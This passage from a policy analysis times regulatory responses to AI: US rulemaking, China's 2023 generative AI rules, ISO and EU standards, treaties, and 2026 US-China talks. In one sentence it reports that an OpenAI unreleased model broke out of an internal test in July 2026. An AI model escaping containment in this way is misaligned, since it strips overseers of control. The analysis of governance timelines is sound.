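| GAO, 2009 | 16 rules from four agencies, issued 2006–2008 | When the agency estimates that it began | Mean just over 4 years (about 1 to nearly 14) |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 significant OSHA standards, issued 1981–2010 | First public sign of work on the standard | Mean 7 years 9 months (15 months to 19 years) |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, 1996 to mid-2016 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Mean 2.4 years, or 4.4 with an advance notice |
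| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, issued 2005–2014 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Median 401 days |

The Public Citizen and Cato studies measure from the same event and cover similar rules, so much of the gap between 2.4 years and 401 days is probably because the first figure is a mean and the second is a median. In Cato's data, 46% of the rules took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years, including six that took more than ten. Those 40 rules add at least seven months to the mean and hardly affect the median. Cato also included 22 rules that agencies published in final form before listing them in the agenda. Without these, the median rises to 440 days.

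OSHA's average is high because its standards generally take a long time, rather than because of a few extreme cases. The dates GAO lists give a median of about 7.8 years, almost the same as the mean, and only 13 of the 58 standards were finished within four years. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because GAO could time only finished standards. OSHA's silica dust standard, for example, had been in progress since 1997 and was not finished until 2016.

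Timing also varies widely by agency. In GAO's 2009 sample, the four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took just over a year on average, while the four from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years. Estimates for a single agency also differ. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averaged 5.5 years in GAO's sample, which included two drinking-water rules that grew out of an expert panel's earlier work. Cato found that the EPA's air office typically took 2.5 years, and Johnson found in *Ossification's Demise* that EPA rules from 2001 to 2005 generally took 1.5 to 2 years.

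GAO chose its 16 rules at random within the offices it studied, but warned that they do not represent all agencies or all rules. Its start dates are also rough, because officials said staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the rulemaking officially began. The date a rule was first listed in the Unified Agenda is firmer, but it leaves out any earlier work.

None of the four studies includes a rule finished after mid-2016, so their figures do not show the effect of later court decisions and presidential orders.

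### Which figure suits a first rule on frontier AI

Cato's median is too short an estimate for a contested first rule on frontier AI. Its sample includes many rules from agencies that issue them routinely, such as the agency that runs Medicare, whose median was just over a year. An AI agency would have to define its terms and defend its approach for the first time, against companies with a lot of money at stake.

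Public Citizen's figure for economically significant rules with an advance notice is a better match. An agency uses an advance notice to say that it is considering a rule and to ask for information, which it would probably want to do for frontier AI. Such rules took 4.4 years on average, or 4.7 if they also needed a detailed study of the effects on small businesses. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* points out that nobody knows whether the advance notice itself causes delay or is just a sign that a rule is complicated or disputed. This matters less for a forecast because a frontier AI rule would be both complicated and disputed.

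Agencies can go faster when the White House or Congress pushes them. Cato counted 61 major rules agencies completed by the end of 2012 under two laws from 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act on finance and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. The count leaves out rules finished later, and Dodd-Frank alone called for hundreds. Deadlines also seem to help. The nine OSHA standards for which Congress or a court set a timetable took 55 months on average, while the rest took about 100. Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

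A first frontier AI rule might therefore take about two years if the agency has a deadline and strong political support, four to five years in the central case, and nearly eight if the agency is as slow as OSHA. These estimates exclude any time Congress needs to give the agency its powers and any delay from lawsuits. In 4.4 years, the time horizon of the best models would double 8 to 18 times, given doubling times of 89 to 196 days.

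Rulemaking that takes more than four years also outlasts a presidential term. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report regularly on their training and safety tests, about ten months after President Biden ordered work on such reporting. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

### Whether added procedure has slowed agencies down

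Marchant's claim that rulemaking has "ossified" comes from a long dispute among administrative lawyers. Thomas McGarity set out the argument in 1992, dating the problem to the mid-1970s and blaming presidents as well as courts and Congress. He thought agencies often avoided making rules at all.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee compared Interior Department rules from 1950–1975 with rules from 1976–1990, when ossification should have set in. They found mixed and relatively weak evidence of ossification, and the department could still issue many rules relatively quickly. They reached a similar conclusion about all federal agencies since 1983 in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012). For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), they surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that fears about procedure may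 be exaggerated.

OSHA's average time to develop a standard rose from 70 months for those finished in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, so GAO saw no clear trend. Johnson found that the EPA needed little extra time for the rules with the heaviest procedural requirements. Jordan (2000) argued that court review hampers agencies less than critics claim and can make them reason more carefully.

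In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, law professor Richard Pierce (2012) replied that nothing in the Interior Department study contradicts the ossification thesis. He defines ossification as needing a lot of agency resources as well as a long time. On that definition, an agency could finish its rules promptly and still be ossified, if each rule took so much staff time that the agency attempted fewer. This is hard to check. When GAO asked four agencies in 2009 how much staff time their rules took, none could produce reliable records. Johnson raised the related problem that rules may look quick because agencies have stopped using notice and comment for the most contentious ones.

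Public Citizen's figures best support a slowdown. Economically significant rules took an average of 3.4 years if finished in 2015 and 3.8 years if finished in the first half of 2016, compared with 2.4 years over the whole period. But averages by finishing year rise whenever agencies clear a backlog of old rules, and the rules finished in 2016 included the silica standard, which took more than 19 years.

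When a rule goes through White House review and takes years, the delay may come from uncertainty about the policy or a dispute inside the agency rather than from the review, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). Legal Planet estimated that formal White House review took only 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules, though this excludes any time agencies spent preparing for the review.

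On balance, the studies give little reason to think that procedure has slowed rulemaking much in general, but they are less informative about the most disputed rules, which an AI rule would resemble. An exemption from White House review would probably cut only a few months from a four-year rulemaking.

Speed can also have drawbacks. OSHA took 1.3 years to issue the fastest of its 58 standards, which updated the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, but a court later struck down the whole standard. After losing twice in court over the chemical benzene, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard.

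### What would slow an AI licensing rule

Mark and Scher examine a system in which developers would need a government licence to train or release a powerful model, and conclude that no agency has the authority to run it. The Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance, and in 2024 judges stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology works on AI standards but cannot enforce them. Congress would therefore have to act first, and Mark and Scher warn that creating a new agency could take years.

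The agency would then have to support its definitions and thresholds with evidence, because courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". If new models made its cost estimates or safety tests outdated during the comment period, the agency might have to redo the analysis or even publish a new proposal.

Making a new AI agency independent of the president would no longer exempt it from White House review. Independent regulators such as the SEC used to be exempt, but the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends review to them. The change already affects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a licensing agency that Mark and Scher use as a model for AI, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Another order, described in The Jackpot's *Trump’s Deregulatory Sweep*, tells agencies to identify at least ten existing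 regulations to eliminate for each new one, but a new AI agency would have no existing rules of its own to offer.

Repealing a rule has become easier. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* reports that an October 2025 memorandum cut the maximum length of White House review from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions, and to 14 for some repeals. The shorter limits do not apply to new safety rules.

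The Paperwork Reduction Act could cause delays long after the first rule is in place. An agency needs OMB's approval before it asks ten or more people or companies identical questions. A reporting rule for frontier developers would probably need this approval even if there are fewer than ten of them, because OMB's regulations treat any reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as covering at least ten.

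Mark and Scher estimate that the approval process takes up to 208 days, but that figure leaves out OMB's own 60-day review. The steps they list add up to 268 days. Some agencies might be faster, since 120 of those days are for approving two public notices. An agency may be able to accommodate this delay when it writes its first rule, but Mark and Scher expect it to need a new approval each time it updates its safety requirements. OpenAI's median interval between frontier model releases is 56 days, so at that rate it would release four or five during a 268-day approval.

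Broader questions would reduce the number of approvals. For example, the agency could ask developers to describe any dangerous capabilities they had tested for, without specifying the tests in the question. It would then find it harder to compare companies' answers.

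## Timing China's 2023 generative AI rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), brought its generative AI rules into force 126 days after publishing the first draft. A US agency might need more than twice that long to get permission to send AI developers a set of standard questions. The Chinese rules, called the Interim Measures, cover chatbots, image generators and other services that produce content for the public. They took effect 258 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. At the rates measured so far, the time horizon of the best models would double about once between the first draft and the date the rules took effect, compared with at least six times for the EU AI Act.

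### The dates

| Date in 2023 | Step | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April | The CAC publishes a draft | 0 |
| 10 May | Public comments close | 29 |
| 23 May | The CAC approves the measures | 42 |
| 10 July | The CAC and six other bodies sign the order | 90 |
| 13 July | The CAC posts the final text | 93 |
| 15 August | The measures take effect | 126 |
| 31 August | The first approved chatbots open to the public | 142 |

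Cao's *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation* (2023) reported the draft and the comment deadline on the day the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published them. The dates of approval, signature and effect come from the signed order in the official Chinese text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* dates publication to 10 July, but the CAC's official web page, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), is time-stamped 13 July. Counting from 13 July, companies had 33 days to prepare before the measures took effect.

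The longest step was the 48 days between the CAC's approval and the signing of the order, compared with 29 days for public comment. The order records the consent of six other bodies, including the planning agency and the ministries of science and public security. Getting their agreement probably took much of that time.

### Why the CAC could act quickly

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, which ministries can adopt themselves, whereas a statute has to go through the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that neither the Congress nor the State Council, China's cabinet, took part in making the recent AI regulations.

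A ministry needs a basis in existing law before it can impose new duties. The CAC relied on laws covering cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The legislature had passed the first three between 2016 and 2021, and the 126 days do not include that work. Companies also cannot ask a Chinese court to strike down a departmental rule, so the CAC had less reason than a US agency to spend years preparing for a lawsuit.

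The CAC could also reuse its own earlier rules. Its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app, created a registry where developers file information about how they train and use their algorithms. The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as deepfakes) and the generative AI rules both used the same registry. Sheehan found that the April draft covered almost exactly the same ground as the deep synthesis rules, with more emphasis on text and training data.

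Those earlier rules had taken years to prepare. The Communist Party began looking for ways to control recommendation algorithms in 2017, after a backlash against ByteDance's news apps. Concerns about deepfakes, prompted by face-swap videos, moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Counting from 2017, China took about six years to produce the Interim Measures.

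The 258-day figure is a better measure of China's response to ChatGPT than the 41 days between its launch and 10 January 2023, when the deep synthesis rules took effect. The CAC finished those rules five days before the launch, and they technically covered most generative AI, but the CAC itself thought them inadequate for chatbots. Neither figure is a good guide to how long China would take to respond to a problem its officials had not already worked on.

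### What changed between the draft and the final text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and Sun and Zeng compared the draft with the final version. Most of the main changes made the rules easier to comply with.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
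| Development without a public service | Arguably covered | Exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must work to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited content | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop, remove and report it, with no three-month deadline |
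| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Include fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension, but no fines |

The first change is less clear-cut than it looks in English, because the Chinese draft contained an ambiguity that the final text removed. Huang and colleagues' translation applies the draft to research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence could also mean that the draft covers development only when it leads to a public service.

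The accuracy duties matter more, because no developer could have met the original ones. Language models sometimes invent facts, and developers train them on more internet text than anyone can fully check. Sun and Zeng think several changes came from legal experts and from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime.

The political leadership may also have influenced the changes. In late April 2023, after the draft came out, the Politburo called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI and its risks. The official Q&A on the measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists this instruction first among the reasons for the rules. The CAC approved a text only 13 days after comments closed. The public dates do not show whether that text already contained the softer duties or the other ministries added them later.

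Some changes broadened the rules, which now explicitly cover foreign services that people in China can use and let the CAC have such services blocked. The final text also gave users duties. It kept the requirement to uphold "Core Socialist Values", which shows the limits of the consultation. Sheehan describes the Chinese debate on AI rules as unusually lively, but only within bounds that the party sets.

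A 29-day consultation was therefore long enough to expose at least one serious mistake. It is less clear what a longer one would have found or who else might have taken part.

### Enforcement and the first approvals

Baidu opened its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, to the general public on 31 August 2023, and two other companies followed the same day, according to DW's *China* (2023). This was 16 days after the rules took effect and 274 days after ChatGPT's launch. China Daily (2023) named eight companies and institutes in the first batch, and Sun and Zeng cite a report of eleven approvals by 4 September.

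The companies had probably begun the approval process before the rules took effect on 15 August, since the security assessment and the algorithm registry already existed. The approvals also relaxed an existing restriction, and TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) described them as a softening of Beijing's stance. The CAC effectively controlled which chatbots could open fully to the public before it had a specific rule for them, so dating enforcement from 15 August may make it look later than it was.

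The law firm Haldanes describes two filing systems that have grown out of these rules, one for certain algorithms and another for generative AI models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025. The total reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed the filing, or about two a day. Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had registered with local offices.

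These totals show that the CAC can process many filings, but not how long a company waits. To calculate that, an analyst would need the date of each application.

Many products were also still breaking the rules nearly three years after the Interim Measures took effect. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly AI digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products for violations.

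### Other Chinese measures

The Interim Measures were the fastest of five Chinese AI rules.

| Rule | Draft | In force | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 186 |
| AI with human-like interaction, such as companion chatbots | 27 December 2025 | July 2026 | 186 to 216 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
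| Labels on AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 352 |

The CAC issued the rules on recommendation algorithms 126 days after their draft, the same time the generative AI rules took to go from draft to legal effect. The labelling rules took longest, partly because companies had 178 days to prepare after the regulators issued them. Services had to add visible labels and hidden data to the content they produce, which takes more engineering than filing a form. Five months after the labelling rules took effect, the regulators were cracking down on false information spread without AI labels, according to Merits & Tree's February 2026 issue.

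A departmental rule can also take years. Chinese regulators published draft rules on the online marketing of financial products on 31 December 2021. Eight agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and it took effect on 30 September, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *汉坤专递* (2026). The process took 1,734 days, longer than the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force.

Seven agencies signed the generative AI rules, so a small number of signatories does not explain their speed. Urgency is a more likely reason, because ChatGPT had made chatbots a pressing subject for Chinese officials and companies. A better estimate for a typical Chinese AI rule is therefore six months to a year, rather than 126 days, though this excludes drafts that regulators have not finished.

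### The general AI law

China has moved much more slowly on a general AI law. In June 2023, while the CAC was finishing the Interim Measures, the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for the legislature. More than 1,250 days later, China still has no such law.

In 2026, officials repeatedly promised progress on AI legislation. The justice minister said in March that the government would speed up research on it. In its annual plan in May, the State Council called for faster work on a comprehensive law, but the legislature's own plan left the law at the research and drafting stage, with a review "as appropriate", according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). The national planning agency promised on 31 July to speed up the law, IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. It made a similar promise on 3 November, but Caixin's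 *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) mentions no date for a draft.

The law is still in the decision stage of the four-stage scheme because the government has not submitted a bill. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions about two months apart, so passing one would usually take at least another four months.

Part of the delay is deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China makes rules for particular uses first and will pass a unified law when conditions are right. This lets regulators learn from each rule before they write the next. Sheehan points out that frequent changes can confuse companies, some of which have had to make more than five filings for one app. Chinese regulators accept these problems in order to keep up with the technology.

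But departmental rules have less legal authority than a statute. Zhi wants the legislature or the State Council to give algorithm filing and security assessments a stronger legal basis, which would make them easier to enforce. China has adopted AI rules quickly when its existing laws could support them, but it has been slow to replace those laws with broader ones.

### Content rules and loss of control

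The Interim Measures are weak evidence of how quickly China would act on the risk that people lose control of an AI system. According to the official questions and answers, the rules address false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias. The CAC's main job is controlling online content, so it already had experts, powers and a registry suited to much of this work. Sheehan expected the CAC's leading role to become less secure as regulation moved into areas such as frontier AI research.

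The final text added an exemption for companies that develop AI without offering it to the public. This made the rules less burdensome for researchers, but it also excluded the riskiest internal experiments. If a Chinese company's unreleased model broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the measures would probably not apply.

China has produced guidance on these risks quickly. In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years. Its principles include preventing loss of control, and it warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself. But companies have no general legal duty to follow the framework. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is turning such principles into rules for AI agents.

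Those rules could plausibly take effect within a year of a published draft if a ministry can base them on existing law and reuse the registry. Rules for unreleased models would be harder, because regulators would need both access to the models and people who know how to test them. If these rules also needed a new statute, the general AI law would be the closest precedent.

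## Timing technical standards and treaties

Standards bodies and treaty conferences both need many parties to agree, so the slowest party can delay the others, by an amount that depends on the voting rule. ISO can approve a standard even if a quarter of the votes go against it, while a single government can block a decision in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Treaties usually face a further delay, because governments that have agreed on a text still need domestic approval for it.

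### The stages of an ISO standard

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Experts draft the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The joint rulebook from ISO/IEC (2026) sets out these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee studies whether to propose a standard | Up to 24 months |
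| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks if shortened |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee (optional) | Countries comment, sometimes on several drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | Countries vote on a nearly finished text | 12-week vote |
| Approval | Countries vote on the final text, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8-week vote |
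| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | No separate limit |

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a standards project that doesn't reach the approval stage within 36 months of its acceptance. A committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. ISO (2026) told its members that this single deadline would replace the 18-, 24- and 36-month development tracks on 5 October 2026, and ISO's *Update project timeframe* confirms that the two shorter tracks are gone. The old 36-month track ended with publication, while the new limit ends at the approval stage, so a standard can now come out somewhat later without missing its deadline, although ISO calls the new timeline stricter.

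In ISO's planner for the old tracks, the 24-month and 36-month tracks both allowed about 13 months from preparing the enquiry draft to publication. The 24-month track was a year shorter only because it cut drafting time from 23 months to 11.

Drafting takes so long partly because the committee has to reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. They say such opposition is not a veto, but the committee must respond to every comment and keep revising until its chair judges that the members agree.

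Under the rulebook, committees should also cancel or convert a project that would finish after companies had already adopted another solution. This avoids useless standards, but it makes ISO look faster than it is in any study that averages the development times of published standards only.

### How long ISO/IEC 42001 took

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organization, including who is responsible for it and how to assess its risks. Outside auditors can certify that an organization follows the standard.

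| Date | Step | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019 | The AI committee sets up a group to study whether the standard is justified | About −320 |
| 26 August 2020 | The committee approves and registers the project | 0 |
| By 27 September 2021 | The project reaches the committee stage | By 397 |
| 2 January 2023 | UK comments on the enquiry draft close | 859 |
| 26 August 2023 | Due date | 1,095 |
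| 6 October to 1 December 2023 | Countries vote on the final text | 1,136 to 1,192 |
| 18 December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish the standard | 1,209 |

The first date comes from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), and the next two come from the *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). AI Standards Hub (2022) announced the UK comment deadline, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gives the due date.

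The standard took 1,209 days from approval to publication, 11 days longer than the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. The standard missed its due date by 114 days. Including the preparatory study, the process lasted more than four years. The pandemic may have slowed it, since the committee had to meet online and complained of "call fatigue".

The enquiry and final votes together account for about 20 weeks, or 12% of the 1,209 days, so shortening them would have saved little time. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, but the due date shows that ISO had planned for three years even without delays.

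OpenAI launched ChatGPT 33 days before the UK comment period closed, when the standard's text was nearly finished. This was only a limited problem, because most of what an organization does to manage AI doesn't depend on which model it uses. It would have been a bigger problem for a standard that specified tests for AI models, because such tests can become outdated within months.

### Why the European standards were late

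The AI Act relies on *harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards. A product that meets them is presumed to comply with EU law. A company can comply without them, but it must then work out for itself what a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy means and persuade the authorities that its interpretation is right.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025. The AI Act was still a bill, so the experts had to start work before they knew what the law would require. The Commission later adapted the request to the final law in its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and a later one in August 2025.

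In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the larger working groups commented on them. If countries approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and publish it. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

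If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, so a mistake found at the enquiry could stay in the published text until then. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The European Ombudsman reports that a complainant had already questioned the Commission in early 2025 about transparency and the range of experts on the committee.

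The first standard to support the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that it was approved in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. In those three months the European Commission had to check whether the standard accurately reflected the law, a step described in its *General FAQ*.

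EN 18286 therefore took about three years and five months from the Commission's request to legal effect. It still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to the iTeh standards catalogue, so its dates don't show how much time CEN and CENELEC can save by skipping one. It is also only one part of a broader suite of related standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

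If the EU had kept to its original timetable, the first high-risk duties would have applied 73 days before companies could rely on even this standard. The EU avoided this by postponing the duties in the Digital Omnibus. Companies never had to use the standards, but their absence still delayed binding law, because legislators had set a fixed date for the duties while relying on bodies they did not control to finish the standards in time.

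### From negotiation to a binding treaty

A treaty usually passes through four steps before it binds anyone:

1. **Negotiation.** Governments discuss a text and adopt it.
2. **Signature.** A government signs to show that it intends to join. It must then avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it usually does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties.
3. **Ratification.** The state formally accepts the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve.
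4. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and binds only the states that have accepted it.

In the four-stage scheme, a treaty's enactment stage lasts until the treaty enters into force, because it binds nobody before then. Journalists often report a treaty when governments adopt or sign it, so using the dates of news reports can understate response times by years.

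### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states and separate from the EU, produced the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The treaty commits governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The organization set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether such a treaty was feasible. A second committee began negotiating in April 2022 and finished the text in March 2024. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among those that signed that day.

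Getting this many governments to agree required compromises. They disagreed about whether the treaty should cover private companies, so each party can either apply the treaty's duties to companies directly or deal with the risks in another way. Parties also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security.

The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. It did not have five ratifications by September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, so it could not enter into force before 1 January 2026, more than six years after the first committee was set up. It may have gained ratifications since then, and the Council of Europe's treaty list shows the current number.

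### Autonomous weapons

In November 2013, governments agreed to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text.

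The governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Most other governments wanted to move faster. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks, but a General Assembly majority cannot override an objection in a forum that works by consensus.

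If the experts finish on time, governments will have a text on autonomous weapons about 15 years after the talks began. A binding protocol would then take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it. An earlier protocol under the same convention, which banned blinding laser weapons, entered into force almost three years after it was adopted. At that pace, binding rules on autonomous weapons would take effect in about 2031.

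The ban on blinding lasers also shows that consensus does not always take this long. Governments adopted it in 1995, before any army had used these lasers widely. They were easier to define than autonomy, which comes in degrees, and armies had less to lose by giving them up.

### The treaties on nuclear accidents and the ozone layer

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later.

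The ozone treaties are an intermediate case. Two chemists published the original warning about ozone-depleting chemicals in 1974, and British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, committing themselves to cut production and use of these chemicals. It entered into force in January 1989, 14.5 years after the first warning and 3.6 years after the Antarctic report.

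The table adds the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a later and broader treaty on how states should regulate nuclear power plants.

| Treaty | Start event | Start to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | States needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early notification | Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 months | 1 month | 3 |
| Montreal Protocol | Antarctic ozone report, 1985 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years | 11, with two-thirds of world consumption |
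| Council of Europe AI convention | First committee, 2019 | 4.7 years | At least 1.6 years | 5 parties, including 3 members |
| Nuclear safety | Chernobyl, 1986 | 8.1 years | 2.4 years | 22, including 17 with reactors |
| Autonomous weapons | Decision to hold talks, 2013 | Over 13 years so far | No text yet | 20 for a binding protocol |

The start events differ in kind. For the AI convention and autonomous weapons, timing starts from the date governments agreed to look at the subject. Starting from the first serious warning would make both responses look slower.

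### Why the notification treaty was fast

Chernobyl shocked many governments, since the radiation crossed borders and several of them learned of it from their own instruments. But the shock alone cannot explain the speed, because the same accident also led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments took eight years to adopt.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also supported both treaties. It had existed since 1957, so governments did not have to create a body to receive and pass on reports. In 1985 it had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, which the negotiators could build on. Government experts met in July 1986 and had drafts ready within about four weeks.

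The two treaties differed most in what they required. A state that joins the notification convention has to report an accident that could spread dangerous radiation to another country, and provide information that helps others limit the harm. States have to do little until an accident happens, and every state benefits from its neighbours' promises. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The safety convention deals with how governments license and inspect their own power plants, which gave them more to argue about, and they did not begin serious work on it until the early 1990s.

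It also helped that the notification convention needed only three states to enter into force, so slow parliaments could not hold it up. But a treaty can be in force without binding the countries that matter most. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in December 1986, but the United States did not do so until September 1988. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by requiring countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled to join first, and it took longer to enter into force.

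A treaty on reporting serious AI incidents would be the closest equivalent. Its duties could be similarly narrow, and governments might want early warning of an AI system attacking computers in several countries. But AI has no body like the IAEA with established reporting channels, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a far milder shock than Chernobyl. Companies also hold most of the information, so governments would need national laws requiring companies to report to them first.

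Even if governments adopted an AI treaty in five months, as fast as they adopted the 1986 convention, the time horizon of the best AI models would double about once or twice in that time. The treaty would also address only the detection stage. It would not by itself stop a dangerous experiment, just as the 1986 convention did not make any reactor safer.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

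Two governments can act faster than an international conference can. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

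Leaders can reach an unwritten understanding in one meeting because they don't have to settle the wording or ask a legislature to ratify it. They can also leave out the hardest questions. An understanding that humans will stay "involved" in strikes could mean that an officer approves each one or only switches the system on. A written agreement would force the two sides to choose a meaning or at least to notice that they disagree.

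Spoken promises can bind states under international law. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a spoken assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given Denmark. But the minister had written down what he said, so the court knew what he had promised. The public has only Bessent's summary of the military promise from the Shenzhen talks. Neither government has announced a way to check whether the other is keeping the promise, and a future president could deny it was ever made.

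A short written agreement need not take much longer. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in June 1963, and the link was working by the end of August. The memorandum covered one narrow task and did not need the Senate's approval. If the United States and China want to get their AI incident channel working as quickly, they could write down which incidents to report, how soon, and to whom.

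## Timing courts

A court can apply existing law to a new AI problem as soon as somebody sues, but the judge then has to hear both sides. In five prominent AI lawsuits, the first substantive ruling came between 7 and 15 months after filing. Judges can act within weeks when waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. However, the clearest AI examples are orders against governments rather than AI companies.

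### The stages of a US civil case

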